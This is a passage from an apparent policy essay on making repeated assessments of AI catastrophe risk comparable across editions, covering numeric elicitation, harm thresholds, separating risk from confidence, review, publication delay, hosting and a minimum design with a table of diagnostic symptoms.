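Experts should give numbers even if the published report uses words, because nobody can recover a number from a word such as "low". Assessors can convert the numbers into grades later, and a team that changes the grades can use the original numbers to regrade the old edition.

The scale needs a fixed threshold for harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That is far below the thresholds in the Delphi study and the 2022 forecasting tournament, so reported risk may rise under one definition but not under another. Asking about several thresholds in every edition would show whether experts had become more worried about moderate disasters, extreme ones or both.

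Inflation makes a threshold set in money easier to reach every year. At 3% a year, a $100 billion threshold set in 2025 would be worth about $74 billion in 2025 prices by 2035. Assessed risk could therefore rise even if experts expected the same disasters. The organisers can avoid this by stating the threshold in the prices of a fixed year.

The response format should also allow very small probabilities. If it accepts only whole percentages, someone whose estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.4% will appear to have answered zero both times. Changing the format between editions would cause a different error, because people give far lower estimates when they answer as "1 in X". An assessment that introduces a new format should first use it alongside the old one and assign each respondent to one of them at random.

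### Keeping the risk level apart from confidence

A single grade often combines an assessor's estimate of the risk with their confidence in that estimate. For example, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026 mainly because it was less certain, but a reader who saw only the old and new grades would not know this. Three separate entries would have been clearer: a best estimate of "very low", a statement that confidence had fallen, and a precautionary grade of "low".

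The IPCC already keeps the two apart by attaching a confidence level to each step in its burning embers diagrams.

One objection is that greater uncertainty can justify a higher probability. Suppose an assessor thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 4%, which averages 2.3%. After a safety monitor fails, the assessor considers 0.5%, 2% and 10% equally likely. The middle value is still 2%, but the average, which is what matters when deciding whether to release a model, has risen to 4.2%.

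This is a good reason to publish the range along with the estimate. Readers could then see that the rise came from the upper end, and that better evidence about the monitor might reverse it. They could also see when an assessor has become more certain of a danger even though the estimate hasn't changed.

### Review

Reviewers catch errors, but they can push the conclusions up or down. Pouget and colleagues compare three international models of government review. For the IPCC, 195 governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Governments also approve the summaries of the equivalent body for biodiversity, usually in less detail. The UN committee on atomic radiation lets governments comment on its drafts but not approve them.

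Line-by-line approval gives governments a reason to accept the findings, but also a chance to soften the wording. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach a political compromise. They think the risk of softened wording is greatest where scientists are very uncertain, for example when assigning probabilities to future scenarios. Statements of this kind matter most in an assessment of AI catastrophe.

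Reviewers don't all want the same changes, so if different reviewers comment on the next edition of the International AI Safety Report, its tone could change even if the evidence doesn't. In the interim edition, Ireland's representative recorded a concern that the tone was "excessively negative". For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sent drafts to outside specialists and then to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, senior advisers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to accept.

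Organisers can address this by recording the ratings before anyone outside the panel sees them, then publishing both versions and explaining any difference. The UN panel could similarly collect private ratings from its members before drafting begins. Its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. If 22 of the 40 members think a danger has grown, and 28 think so a year later, the agreed wording might not change, but the private ratings would show the increase.

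### Publication delay

AI Impacts published its latest survey answers 21 months after collecting them. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling at the rate the UN panel cites, it grew by a factor of 8 to 38 in that time. The respondents answered before any of that growth.

A delay also disrupts the cycle, because organisers who are still analysing one edition find it hard to launch the next. If they do launch it, they may repeat errors in the invitations or wording that they haven't yet noticed.

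Publishing quickly also has drawbacks. The UN panel published its September brief before editing was complete, and early figures sometimes need correction. Widely reported results may also influence respondents to the next edition. Organisers could reasonably publish the answers to the anchor questions within about two months, applying exclusion rules they wrote down beforehand, and release the full analysis later. They should label every headline figure with the month in which people answered.

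### Who should run the cycle

A series can last only if some organisation is responsible for continuing it. The British government launched what became the International AI Safety Report with a one-year mandate. Pouget and colleagues proposed giving such a report a permanent host, long-term funding and control by independent scientists. They considered three possible hosts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has long experience of yearly expert reports but limited membership. The network of national AI safety institutes has technical knowledge but includes even fewer countries. The International Science Council is more inclusive, but much of its funding comes project by project.

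They also recommended a second process at the United Nations, with governments closely involved over a cycle of several years. The General Assembly instead chose a panel that reports every year. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations doesn't approve its findings. There are therefore two yearly reports by independent scientists, but no multi-year assessment that governments approve line by line.

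Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 International AI Safety Report partly to complement the UN panel's work. This avoids duplication, but readers can't track dropped topics, such as privacy, from the 2025 edition to the 2026 one. Pouget and colleagues suggested coordinating the report and the panel through formal agreements, joint events and shared advisers. It would help comparison more if the two agreed on which of them will continue each dropped topic and which definitions it will use.

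The UN series may change soon, because the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. By then the panel will probably have published only one comprehensive report.

### A minimum design

Five practices would make most changes between editions interpretable, even for a body with little money.

1. **Ask the anchor questions first, in every edition.** Four or five are enough.
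2. **Run an overlap edition whenever the method changes.** Give half of the respondents the old version and half the new one. With 1,000 respondents and the spread of answers in the AI Impacts survey, the wording effect would have a standard error of 1.45 points, so the edition could detect an effect of about three points. Only 500 people would answer the old question, which would raise the standard error of the trend from 1.03 points to 1.26. That is a modest price for keeping the series.
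3. **Re-rate whatever the last edition rated.** A developer can rate its previous model again with today's tests, and a report's writers can apply today's evidence to last year's definitions. For a forecast, the organisers can instead ask again about the chance of catastrophe given HLMI.
4. **Publish a table of changes with reasons.** Each row should give the old and new ratings, say whether the systems, the evidence, the method or the assessors' judgement changed, and name the finding responsible. "No change" should have a row too.
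5. **Release the data.** This means anonymous individual answers, a code linking each person's answers across editions, the exact questionnaire and the code for the analysis. Small panels may have to withhold details such as nationality so that nobody can identify a member.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report already includes part of the fourth item, in the form of a page listing developments since the previous edition. According to one entry, AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. To serve as a table of changes, the page would also need to show whether each development changed the writers' conclusion about a risk. This would fit the principle, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), that the process behind the reports should be open and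 publicly known.

An overlap edition takes more resources than any other item. Developers have the least excuse for skipping it, because they can run an old test and a new one on the same model in the same week. A survey would need more respondents, and an international report would require applying two definitions to the same evidence.

When a cycle lacks one of these practices, or makes one of the poorer choices above, the published figures often show signs of it.

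| Weakness in the cycle | How it appears in the results |
|---|---|
| No anchor question | The figure jumps in the edition that introduced new wording, then settles at the new level |
| No overlap edition | Supporters and critics of a new method explain the same jump differently, and neither can be refuted |
| No re-rating | Ratings rise with each new model, and nobody can tell whether the old models would now score higher too |
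| No table of changes | A grade moves from one word to the next, and outsiders have to guess why |
| Closed data | A median doubles, and nobody can check how many people moved |
| Changing respondents | The overall average moves more than the averages within each group |
| Uncorrected drop-out | The average rises although the people who answered twice barely changed |
| Habituation | Long-serving panellists drift away from newcomers |
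| Editions only after incidents | Nearly every edition reports a rise, and the falls between incidents never appear |
| Level and confidence in one grade | The grade rises after a monitoring failure and falls again once the monitor works |
| Late publication | Readers credit a rise to events that happened after people answered |
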